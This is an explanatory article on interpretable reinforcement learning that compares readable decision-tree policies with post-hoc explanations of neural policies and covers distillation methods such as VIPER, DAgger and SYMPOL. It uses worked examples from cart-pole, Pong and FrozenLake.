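# Interpretable-by-design reinforcement learning policies versus post-hoc explanation

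## What is the difference between a readable policy and an explanation of an unreadable one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as the software that steers a robot or plays a video game learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can meet. In most current work a neural network computes the policy, and people cannot tell from the network why the agent took one action over another. Researchers can address this by giving the agent a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program, or by keeping the network and explaining its behaviour after training. Both approaches are called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

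### A policy with one test

In cart-pole, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a pole is hinged on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. These two pushes are the actions. The state is the information the agent has at each time step, and it consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The agent earns a reward of one point for each step the pole stays up, and the total over an episode is the return.

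Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used a version in which the agent also had to move the cart to the right and could earn at most 200. They trained a small neural network, which averaged the full 200 over 100 episodes. They then extracted a decision tree from it with VIPER, a method that trains a tree to copy a network's actions. A tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) was enough to earn 200 too.

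To read such a tree, a person starts at the top, compares one feature of the state with a threshold, and follows the branch to a leaf, which names the action. A tree of this size fits into a sentence, such as "if the pole's angular velocity is above zero, push right; otherwise, push left." This rule is only an illustration, because Bastani and colleagues reported the tree's size and return but not its contents. The real tree tested only one of the four numbers, so the other three had no influence on its actions. If it tested angular velocity, a reader could tell without watching an episode that the agent would never turn back in response to the cart drifting too far.

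The network can't be read in the same way, although all of its weights are open to inspection. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared their trees with networks of two layers of 64 neurons. With four inputs and two outputs, such a network has about 4,600 weights and offsets. A person could calculate the action for one state by hand. But the effect of each weight depends on many others, and no single weight corresponds to a statement like "ignore the cart's position".

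The Q-function comes up in nearly everything that follows. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards, and V(s) is the same quantity when the policy picks the first action too. For an episode of fixed length, Bastani and colleagues write it as

Q_t(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V_{t+1}(s′),

where R(s) is the immediate reward, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The whole future sits in the second term. Many algorithms also discount later rewards: with the factor of 0.99 that Vos and Verwer used, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37.

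Suppose 150 steps remain in cart-pole and the pole is tilting badly. Without discounting, the correct push might be worth 150 points and the wrong one only a few, because the policy earns nothing after the pole falls. This large difference makes the state critical. When the pole is nearly upright, the two pushes are worth about the same, since the next push can make up for a poor one.

### Accounts of a network's behaviour

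*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes the main forms of post-hoc explanation. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input image that most affect the choice of action, found for instance by blurring each area and measuring how the output changes. A policy summary shows a few chosen stretches of the agent's behaviour, often around states where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values. A counterfactual gives the smallest change to a state that would have led the agent to act differently. A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that imitates the network in a form people can read.

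Only the surrogate is itself a policy, which makes the terminology confusing. Methods are usually divided by timing. *TREX* (2026), for example, separates agents that are interpretable by construction from agents whose behaviour a separate method interprets after training. By that criterion, a VIPER tree is post-hoc because the network came first. Saulières accordingly lists VIPER under surrogate models, and *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also classifies it as post-hoc. Yet Bastani and colleagues built the tree to serve as a controller whose safety they could prove, not to explain their network.

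Classifying methods by when they produce a readable object conflates how that object was obtained with what chooses the actions once the system is running. For example, a decision tree trained to imitate a neural network can be either a policy or an explanation. If the tree replaces the network, it is a readable policy and should be judged by its return, even if it sometimes disagrees with the network. If the network keeps choosing the actions, the tree is a surrogate, and every disagreement is an error in its description of the network. A surrogate with 90% fidelity, measured over the states the network visits, would name the wrong action about 20 times in a 200-step episode.

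How a readable policy is produced can still affect how well it performs. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) favours learning the readable form from scratch over imitating a network, arguing that direct learning leaves it possible to find the best policy of that form. This argument concerns return and gives no reason to think that a distilled tree is harder to read than one learned directly.

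Reward decomposition doesn't fit fully into either category. Before training, the designer splits the reward into meaningful components, R = Σ R_c, and the agent learns a Q-function for each, so that Q = Σ Q_c. In cart-pole, one component could reward keeping the pole upright and another moving to the right. A person could then see that the agent chose a push because its higher expected reward for keeping the pole upright outweighed its lower expected reward for moving right. The split is part of the agent's design, so it is hardly post-hoc. But where networks compute the Q-functions, their weights are still unreadable, so the person can compare the two values but can't see how the networks produced them.

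### Why keep the network at all?

The best-known case against post-hoc explanation is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin was writing about courts and hospitals, where a model makes one prediction per person, but much of her reasoning also applies to reinforcement learning. If an explanation agreed with the black box everywhere, it would compute the same thing in a form people could follow, and nobody would need the black box. So anyone who still needs the black box has an explanation that is wrong somewhere, and usually cannot tell where.

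A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. In the criminal records Rudin discusses, race correlates with age and with past offences. A surrogate that used race could therefore match the predictions of a model that used only age and past offences, and mislead readers about how the model worked. The same could happen in cart-pole if two features are correlated and the surrogate tests the one that the network mostly ignores. Rudin also objects that someone who keeps a black box and an explanation has two models to troubleshoot.

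This argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against explanations that don't try to reproduce the policy. A recorded episode accurately shows what the network did, so its only possible fault is what it leaves out. Rudin's objection to saliency maps is also about omission. A map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them, and in her example the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Whether an omission matters depends on what the person wanted to know.

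The argument also assumes that a perfectly faithful explanation would be readable, which is not always true. Vos and Verwer note that dtControl, a tool that converts controllers exactly into decision trees, usually produces trees too large to interpret. Such a tree could replace the original controller without anyone understanding the system better.

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. One example in reinforcement learning comes from *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022), which constructs a decision tree that uses the agent's coordinates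 to find its region of the maze and then sends the agent to one of at most four corners. The paper proves that this policy is optimal.

The wider evidence is less favorable to her position. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled trained networks into linear rules, trees and smaller networks. The distilled policies almost always matched the original networks on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already warned against giving up predictive power too readily, because a transparent model might win doctors' trust and still leave patients worse off.

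Rudin grants that interpretable models take expertise to build and lead to hard optimisation problems. One rule she considers would forbid a black box in some high-stakes decisions only where an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) attributes to her a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists. Under either version, cart-pole would be controlled by a decision tree, but whether a walking robot could use a black box would depend on how thoroughly someone had searched for an interpretable alternative.

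### Too large to read

The other reply is that an extracted tree can be too large to read. Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Its return of 4,014 was only about 4% below the network's 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

Lipton's idea of simulatability helps judge whether that policy is readable. In the strict sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this covers both the effort of following one decision and the size of the whole model. In a tree, the two can differ greatly. The half-cheetah tree contains 4,878 tests, but if it were balanced, a single decision would pass through only 12 or 13 of them. A person could check one decision in a few minutes without learning what the policy does in general. Lipton concludes that a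 model is not interpretable just because it is a tree, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network.

Kohler and colleagues raise the same objection to the maze result, where the tree was called interpretable without any measurement. They propose rewriting every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measuring the time it takes to compute an action and the size of the code in bytes. The time stands in for the effort of following one decision, and the size for the effort of reading the whole policy. These are proxies, and a computer's running time doesn't directly measure a person's comprehension, but they prevent a large tree from being counted as readable just because it is a tree.

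There is no agreed limit on how large a policy can be and still count as readable. Vos and Verwer capped their decision trees at 16 leaves, and so at most 15 tests, to keep them interpretable. The workshop paper *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists among the field's open questions how to measure interpretability without user studies, and even how it differs from explainability.

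Besides being small enough to read, a policy must use features that mean something to the reader, a property close to what Lipton calls decomposability. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the Atari game Pong used quantities such as the ball's position and velocity, which they had extracted from the screen beforehand. A tree of the same size that tested the brightness of single pixels would be of little use to a reader.

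### Where a chain of actions leads

Most of this debate developed around classifiers. A model that classifies x-rays makes one decision per patient, and that decision does not affect the next patient's x-ray. But an agent's action changes the state it will face next, so a failure can build up over many steps that each look reasonable in isolation. The agent may crash many steps after the one that made the crash unavoidable.

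Bastani and colleagues tested a 31-node decision tree on a toy version of Pong, where it earned the maximum return of 250 on average over 50 episodes. A formal check then found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball if the ball starts near one side of the screen. Each of those moves looks ordinary on its own. Although the whole tree was available to read, the researchers had to work back from this counterexample to find a region of states where the tree's action was clearly poor.

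A policy can also earn the full return and still have a weakness. In a variant of cart-pole without the movement to the right, both the network and the extracted tree earned 200. Neither was stable, meaning guaranteed to bring the system to rest at its goal, because the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. A reader could not discover this from the tree alone, because stability depends on the physics of the cart and the pole (the P in the formula for Q), which a policy of either kind normally leaves out.

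Measuring a surrogate policy's fidelity by how often it matches the expert's actions can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues give an example with a row of states, where the expert walks left and steps down at the last moment to collect the reward. A policy that always walks left matches the expert in every state except that last one, but earns nothing. Always walking right earns nearly the full reward from the other end, despite disagreeing with the expert in almost every state. Someone who chose the surrogate that agreed most with the expert would therefore pick the policy that always walks left.

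Several post-hoc methods deal with sequences directly. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) compares the likely states and outcomes of the agent's policy with those of an alternative the user has in mind. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) explains an action by the outcomes expected at each later step. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) looks for a better course of events that differs from the real one in at most k actions. *ACTER* (2024), which uses counterfactual sequences to diagnose failures, notes that the cause of an outcome may lie in the features of the state, in earlier states and actions, or in the agent's goals. Users can ask what happens next and what would have happened otherwise about trees as much as about networks, since reading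 all 31 nodes of the Pong tree doesn't tell them where the ball will go.

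## How is a neural policy turned into a decision tree?

A common way to get a decision-tree policy is to train a neural network first and then fit a tree to the network's actions. This is called distillation, with the network as the teacher and the tree as the student. Bastani and colleagues justify it with an argument from earlier work on model compression that networks outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better solutions. If so, a tree may be able to represent a good policy even when training the tree directly by trial and error would not have found it.

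### Copying recorded actions

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Researchers run the teacher for many episodes and record each state and the action the teacher chose. Any standard decision-tree algorithm can then fit a tree to these labelled examples.

The usual choice is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation of a Python library that includes CART, describes the procedure. CART considers pairs of a feature and a threshold, splits the examples by each pair, and keeps the pair that leaves the two groups least mixed. One common measure of how mixed a group is, called Gini impurity, is

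H = Σ p_k (1 − p_k),

where p_k is the share of the group's examples that have action k. CART averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes.

Suppose 100 recorded cart-pole states are paired with 50 pushes to the left and 50 to the right, which gives an impurity of 0.5. Splitting them by the pole's angular velocity might produce two groups of 50, each with 45 pushes one way and 5 the other, which lowers the impurity to 0.18. Splitting by the cart's position might leave 30 pushes one way and 20 the other in each group, for an impurity of 0.48. CART would pick angular velocity, then repeat the search inside each group until it reached a depth limit or had too few examples left to split. Each leaf gets the most common action among its examples. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, CART can minimise the squared error instead, and each leaf gives the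 average action.

CART picks the best split at each node without looking ahead, so it can miss a good tree. For example, if the correct push is right whenever the pole's angle and angular velocity have the same sign, and left otherwise, a tree with three tests can get every state right. But splitting on either feature alone leaves both groups half left and half right, so the correct first split appears to give no improvement. According to scikit-learn, finding the best tree is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, so practical algorithms use greedy search like this.

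Behaviour cloning is still used. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted their initial trees to recorded teacher actions. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did the same for teams of simulated drones that search for targets and send each other messages. They recorded 100,000 state-action pairs over 1,000 episodes and fitted one tree per drone. With the raw observations (14 numbers for position, velocity and local sensing), the trees matched the networks' actions only 78.2% of the time. Fidelity rose to 97.9% with hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.

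Features matter so much because a tree tests them one at a time. A tree that has only coordinates needs many small steps to approximate a distance. Even with the better features, the drones' trees had about 1,800 tests each at a depth of 15.

### Where copying breaks down

A cloned tree learns from states the teacher visited. Once the tree is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. After one wrong push in cart-pole, the pole may lean further than it ever did under the teacher, and the tree has no examples of what to do there. It's then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from the states it learned from.

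Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the student chooses a different action from the teacher with probability ε on the states the teacher visits. Then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. Roughly, one factor of T counts the steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps that can go wrong afterwards. Over 200 steps with ε = 0.001, a student that somehow stayed on the teacher's states would make a mistake in about one episode in five. The bound allows an extra cost of 40 per episode. This isn't just a loose estimate, because there are problems where the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

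Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. A simple linear controller learned to steer from the screen image by copying a person's driving. Recording more of the person's laps did not reduce the controller's falls, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, a situation missing from its examples.

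This weakness matters less for a surrogate, which only has to describe the states the network visits, and the recording contains those states.

### Letting the student act

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is behaviour cloning, in which the teacher acts and the student learns from the recording. In every later round, the student acts, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. A new student then learns from these examples and those from all earlier rounds. After the last round, the researchers keep whichever student did best in validation.

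The dataset now gains the missing examples from states the student reaches by making mistakes. When Mario gets stuck, for example, it gains states right next to an obstacle, each paired with the action the planner would take to get free. On the racing track, with one lap of training per round, the student almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

Early students can also fill the dataset with useless states, such as hundreds of moments when Mario is stuck in one place. DAgger can therefore let the teacher take some of the actions during data collection. In Mario, halving the teacher's share each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980 when the student acted alone from the second round on. The stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 in length.

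DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state on request. This is a burden for a person but easy for a neural policy, which computes its action for each state. The label is only as good as the network's action in that state, which may be poor if such states were rare in training.

The controllers in these two games were linear, not trees. Kohler and colleagues provide broader evidence from about 40,000 distilled policies. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots, but this comparison pooled trees with the other types of student model.

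### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. A wrong push when the pole is nearly upright counts as much as one that makes it fall. A small tree cannot match the teacher everywhere, so it matters which disagreements are left. The teacher's Q-function contains this information, and Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to use it. VIPER works in rounds:

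1. Run the current policy for M episodes. In the first round this is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every visited state with the teacher's action and add it to the dataset D, which keeps the examples from all earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new dataset D′ from D, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight, w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).
4. Fit a decision tree to D′ with CART.
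5. Repeat for N rounds, then return the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight is the difference between the value of following the teacher and the value of the worst available action. Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 10 and 9.8. The teacher picks the first action, so the weight is 0.2. In another state the Q-values are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10, and VIPER draws this state 50 times as often as the first.

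This can change the training data considerably. If 2% of the states in D had a weight of 10 and the rest 0.2, the critical 2% would make up about half of D′. CART needs no modification and still looks for the splits that best separate the actions, but a split that gets the critical states right now reduces the impurity much more.

The weight is a cautious estimate because it is calculated as if any mistake would be the worst one. In a state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, choosing the second action instead of the first would reduce the expected return by only 0.1, yet the state has a weight of 10. CART would also treat the two possible mistakes as equally bad. This problem doesn't arise with only two actions, because only one mistake is possible.

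Some teachers have no Q-function. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network that outputs a probability for each action, without necessarily learning what each action is worth. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues use

Q(s, a) = log π*(s, a),

where π*(s, a) is the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s. The formula comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. An agent that is optimal in this sense chooses better actions exponentially more often, so differences in log-probability match differences in value.

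If V is the value of the teacher's preferred action, a teacher that splits its probability 55 to 45 between two actions gives a weight of about 0.2, and one that splits it 99 to 1 gives a weight of about 4.6. For a teacher trained in some other way, these weights measure how strongly the teacher favors one action, which may differ from how much the choice matters, because a network can give one action a very high probability in a state where any action would work.

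Kohler and colleagues did not use this substitute. They ran the weighted version of DAgger only with teachers that had learned a Q-function over a fixed list of actions. This excluded the simulated robots, whose actions were continuous, so there was no list over which to take the minimum.

### What the performance bound covers

Bastani and colleagues first prove that the teacher's return minus the student's return exactly equals T times the student's average loss over the states it visits. The loss at each step is V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the student's action and V and Q are the teacher's values. It measures how much return would be lost by taking the student's action once and then following the teacher. So a student that makes only mistakes with small losses must get nearly as high a return as the teacher.

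The loss is hard to minimise directly, so the algorithm they analyse replaces it with an upper bound that uses the weight w(s). The result for that algorithm is that, with high probability, one of the students produced over N rounds satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T ε_N + Õ(1).

Here J is the expected return with its sign reversed, so lower is better. ε_N is the weighted error of the best policy of the permitted type, averaged over all the states collected in training. The last term does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

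The corresponding bound for DAgger is J(teacher) + u T ε_N + Õ(1), where ε_N counts unweighted errors and u is the most harm a single wrong action can do in any state. DAgger's bound therefore treats every mistake as the worst possible one, while the new bound weights each mistake by the state in which it happens.

Suppose a cart-pole episode lasts 200 steps and one wrong push at a bad moment can lose 150 points. A student errs in 1% of states, but only in states with a weight of 0.2. If we ignore the last term, DAgger's bound on the loss is 150 × 200 × 0.01 = 300 points, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum return. The weighted bound is 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.4 points.

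Neither bound strictly covers decision trees. Both proofs treat training as a game in which the learner repeatedly picks a policy and sees its errors. They assume that the learner's average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far achieves this if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl, and has a single lowest point. A tree's loss is not strongly convex, because changing which feature a test uses makes the predictions jump. CART's greedy search may not even find the best tree for a single round's data.

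Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic, but later descriptions can omit the condition on the loss. For example, in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) summarise VIPER's steps and then write that such a procedure is guaranteed to find a student that performs well on the states it visits.

Another obstacle is the number of rounds, N, which the theorem requires to grow with T² and with the square of the largest possible loss. If both T and that loss were 200, N would be on the order of a billion, ignoring constants. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds for Pong. The theory gives a good reason to weight states by how much the choice of action matters, but the evidence that VIPER's trees perform well comes from running them.

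### Nine actions out of ten, and no reward

In the row of states from Bastani and colleagues' paper, the student that agrees most with the teacher earns nothing. The states run from −k to k, and an episode has T = 3(k + 1) steps, so with k = 9, T is 30. The agent starts at state 0. Stepping down from state −8 earns 30, and reaching state 9 earns slightly less, say 29.5. Nothing else earns a reward. The teacher walks left to state −8, steps down and earns 30.

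A student that always goes left walks past state −8, drops off the end of the row and earns 0. It passes through ten states and differs from the teacher in only one, so its fidelity is 90%. A student that always goes right earns 29.5. It also passes through ten states but agrees with the teacher only in the last one, where right is the only move available, so its fidelity is 10%. In a longer row, the first student's fidelity would be even closer to 100% and the second's even closer to 0%.

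The loss V(s) − Q(s, a) explains the result. Going left at state −8 loses all 30 points. Going right loses nothing at states 0 to 7, because a teacher that took over after the step would still have time to walk back and collect the 30. The only loss from going right is 0.5, at the step from 8 to 9. Subtracting the total losses of 30 and 0.5 from 30 gives the returns of 0 and 29.5.

However, VIPER's resampling would not have fixed the problem in this example. A state's weight depends on its worst action, and here an unavailable action, such as stepping down from state 0, ends the episode with no reward. Every state from −8 to 8 therefore has the same weight of 30. If these two students were the only candidates, the one that always goes left would still fit the resampled data better. So the example supports the loss that VIPER approximates, but not VIPER's way of approximating it.

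A tree's return therefore can't be reliably inferred from its fidelity alone. Farooq and Iqbal report 97.9% fidelity, but this figure doesn't show whether the 2.1% of actions that differ are harmless. They checked this separately by simulating the original networks, whose rates on the safety properties were within 0.6 percentage points of those calculated from the trees.

### How large the trees become

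Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with unweighted DAgger on Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The teacher was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. It played from the screen image and scored a perfect 21. The trees received symbolic inputs such as the ball's position. The inputs can differ because training a tree requires only the actions and Q-values from the teacher for each moment of play.

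They trained trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

The DAgger tree is 27 times as large as the VIPER tree at a score of 20, and about 10 times as large at the perfect score. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes accuracy on critical states. The comparison supports this, since the weighting is the main difference between the two methods, but it covers only one game. Kohler and colleagues later found that the weighted method also did best on a set of four Atari games with symbolic inputs, although they ran each method only five times per game.

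The resulting trees may be too large for a person to read. The 127-node tree has 63 tests and 64 leaves, four times the 16-leaf limit that Vos and Verwer set for an interpretable tree. Winning the last point takes 769 nodes, about six times as many. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because they are faster to verify, and the 769-node tree was small enough to verify.

MoËT, an attempt to improve on VIPER, trains several trees for different regions of the state space and combines them. According to Saulières, a variant of MoËT did better than VIPER on both fidelity and reward. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, judged the gain too small to justify the more complicated policy, which is no longer a single tree whose tests each use one feature.

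### Trees for several agents

Distillation gets harder when agents have to work together. The simplest extension, which Milani and colleagues call IVIPER, runs VIPER separately for each agent while the other agents keep using their networks. Each tree therefore learns to cooperate with expert teammates, but if trees replace all the networks, its teammates will be other small trees that make mistakes.

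MAVIPER trains the trees together. It collects examples with all of the trees acting, then grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before choosing a split for one agent, it predicts whether the other agents' finished trees will choose the right action in each example. It drops examples where too few are predicted to do so, since one agent's correct action may help little if its teammates fail. It also changes how states are weighted, averaging the loss from an agent's worst action over the other agents' possible actions.

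Milani and colleagues tested both methods on three small simulated tasks, with trees at most six levels deep. In one task, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is real. MAVIPER's defenders divided the work, with each tree relying mostly on features of a different target. Both of IVIPER's trees relied mostly on features of the real target, which left the other target uncovered and could reveal which one was real. Against a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of episodes, compared with 33% for IVIPER's. The difference was smaller in the other tasks, and it wasn't significant in some settings of a predator-and-prey task.

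Joint training takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues developed a successor, HYDRAVIPER, that coordinates the trees through the choice of training examples. It weights each state by the team's average Q-values, so that all teammates learn from the same critical states, and then fits each tree separately. In their tests on coordination tasks and simulated traffic signals, it matched the performance of the best earlier methods in a fraction of the running time.

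## Can a decision-tree policy be trained without a neural teacher?

A distilled tree is trained to match a network rather than to earn a high return, so it may use its few tests to copy behaviour that doesn't improve its return. Without a tight size limit, it can also keep growing without getting better at the task. Ringer and Tokic allowed their distilled trees up to 1,024 leaves, and the cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task required, presumably because extra leaves still improved its match with the teacher.

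Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show the problem with imitating a teacher using FrozenLake, where an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. They gave VIPER an optimal teacher and limited its trees to depth 3, or at most seven tests and eight leaves. On a 12×12 grid, the teacher often walked through the right-hand side. VIPER's tree used leaves for that side, although its own policy never went there, and it failed to avoid holes on the left. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19. A tree of the same depth, optimised directly for return, scored 0.68. More training examples would not close this gap, because a tree of that size can't represent the teacher's policy.

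### The best tree of a given depth

Vos and Verwer found the better tree with mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver maximises a linear formula and some of the variables are yes-or-no choices. The method needs a complete list of states, transition probabilities and rewards. Its central variable, x(s, a), is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The solver maximises

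Σ x(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the average reward for the action. For every state s, it must also satisfy

Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a) P(s′, a, s),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, γ is the discount factor, and the last sum runs over all previous states and actions. The agent therefore leaves each state as often as it starts or arrives there.

The yes-or-no variables define the tree by selecting one feature and threshold for each test and one action for each leaf. Further constraints trace every state to its leaf and set x(s, a) to zero for every action except the one assigned to that leaf. Each state is therefore weighted by how often this tree reaches it, so using leaves for states the tree never reaches does not improve the solver's objective.

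As it runs, the solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper limit on what any tree of that depth could earn. Once the two are within 0.01% of each other, Vos and Verwer count the tree as optimal. The proof covers only trees of the chosen depth and only the problem as specified. Within two hours per run, they obtained it for 7 of 13 small problems:

| Problem | States | VIPER's tree | Best tree of depth 3 |
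|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

VIPER's trees were at or near the optimum in four of the seven environments. The largest shortfall, in XOR, is probably due more to CART's greedy search than to imitation, because the right action there depends on two features jointly. The FrozenLake results are better evidence against imitation.

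The solver ran out of time on the other six problems, so their true optimum is unknown. Its best tree still scored much higher than VIPER's in a game where a tiger chases an antelope (0.52 against −0.10). But in tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, the solver's tree reached only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER's reached 0.80 in about 20 seconds. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It can't handle cart-pole at all, because cart-pole's positions and velocities vary continuously and its states can't all be listed.

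### Why ordinary gradient descent fails

Neural policies learn in such tasks by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters. A basic policy-gradient update is

Δθ = η Σ_t A_t ∇ log π(s_t, a_t),

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the step size, π(s_t, a_t) is the probability of the action taken at step t, and A_t is the discounted reward that followed. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change in the parameters makes that action more likely. Actions that led to high rewards become more probable.

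Gradient-based training works for the action probabilities in a tree's leaves but not for its tests. Suppose a test asks whether the pole's angular velocity is above 0.10, and in the current state it is 0.30. Moving the threshold to 0.11 doesn't change the action, so the gradient is zero. The action changes abruptly, and only when the threshold passes 0.30. Choosing the feature is harder still, because there is no small step from testing angular velocity to testing the cart's position.

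### Soft tests that harden after training

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

μ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·s − φ))).

Here β·s is a weighted sum of all the features, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the curve is. In a tree with one test, the probability of action a is

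π(s, a) = μ(s) π_true(a) + (1 − μ(s)) π_false(a),

where π_true and π_false are the action probabilities in the two leaves. In a deeper tree, each leaf's weight is the product of the probabilities along its path. Every parameter now has a useful gradient, but every leaf also contributes to every decision, so a reader can't follow a single path.

After training, Silva and colleagues therefore harden the tree. At each test they keep only the feature with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight. At each leaf they keep only the most probable action.

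A single cart-pole test shows how this can change what the agent does. Suppose the weights are 1.0 for angular velocity and 0.8 for the pole's angle, with φ = 0 and α = 5. The "true" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and the "false" leaf with probability 0.2. The pole leans to the right by 0.5 and is swinging back at −0.2, in suitable units. The weighted sum is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so μ = 0.73, and the soft tree pushes right with probability 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.71. Hardening drops the angle, so the test becomes whether angular velocity is above 0. It is −0.2, so the hard tree pushes left.

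Mixing the leaves can cause the same problem even if the test uses only one feature. Suppose μ = 0.55, and the leaves push right with probabilities 0.55 and 0.05. The soft tree pushes right only 33% of the time, but the hard tree uses only the first leaf and always pushes right.

In Silva and colleagues' experiments, hardening the trees barely changed the average return in cart-pole, from 500 to 499.5, but cut it from 97.9 to −88 in lunar lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. A small neural network averaged 87.7 in lunar lander, so the paper's claim to match or beat networks in every task holds only for the soft trees, not for the hardened ones that people can read. Vos and Verwer also tried the hardened trees on their 13 problems, but left them out of the analysis because they did no better than a random policy.

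### Keeping the tests hard during training

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that avoids hardening because the tree is already hard whenever it acts. Each test stores a weight and a threshold for every feature but uses only the feature with the largest weight. It passes the difference between that feature and its threshold through a sigmoid and rounds the result to 0 or 1.

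Rounding would make the gradient zero, so SYMPOL uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when calculating updates. With an angular velocity of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, the sigmoid gives 0.55, which rounds to 1, and the agent follows the "true" branch. For the update, SYMPOL uses the slope of the unrounded sigmoid, about 0.25, so training can adjust the threshold. It handles the choice of feature the same way. The update is approximate, but the rewards that drive it come from the hard tree.

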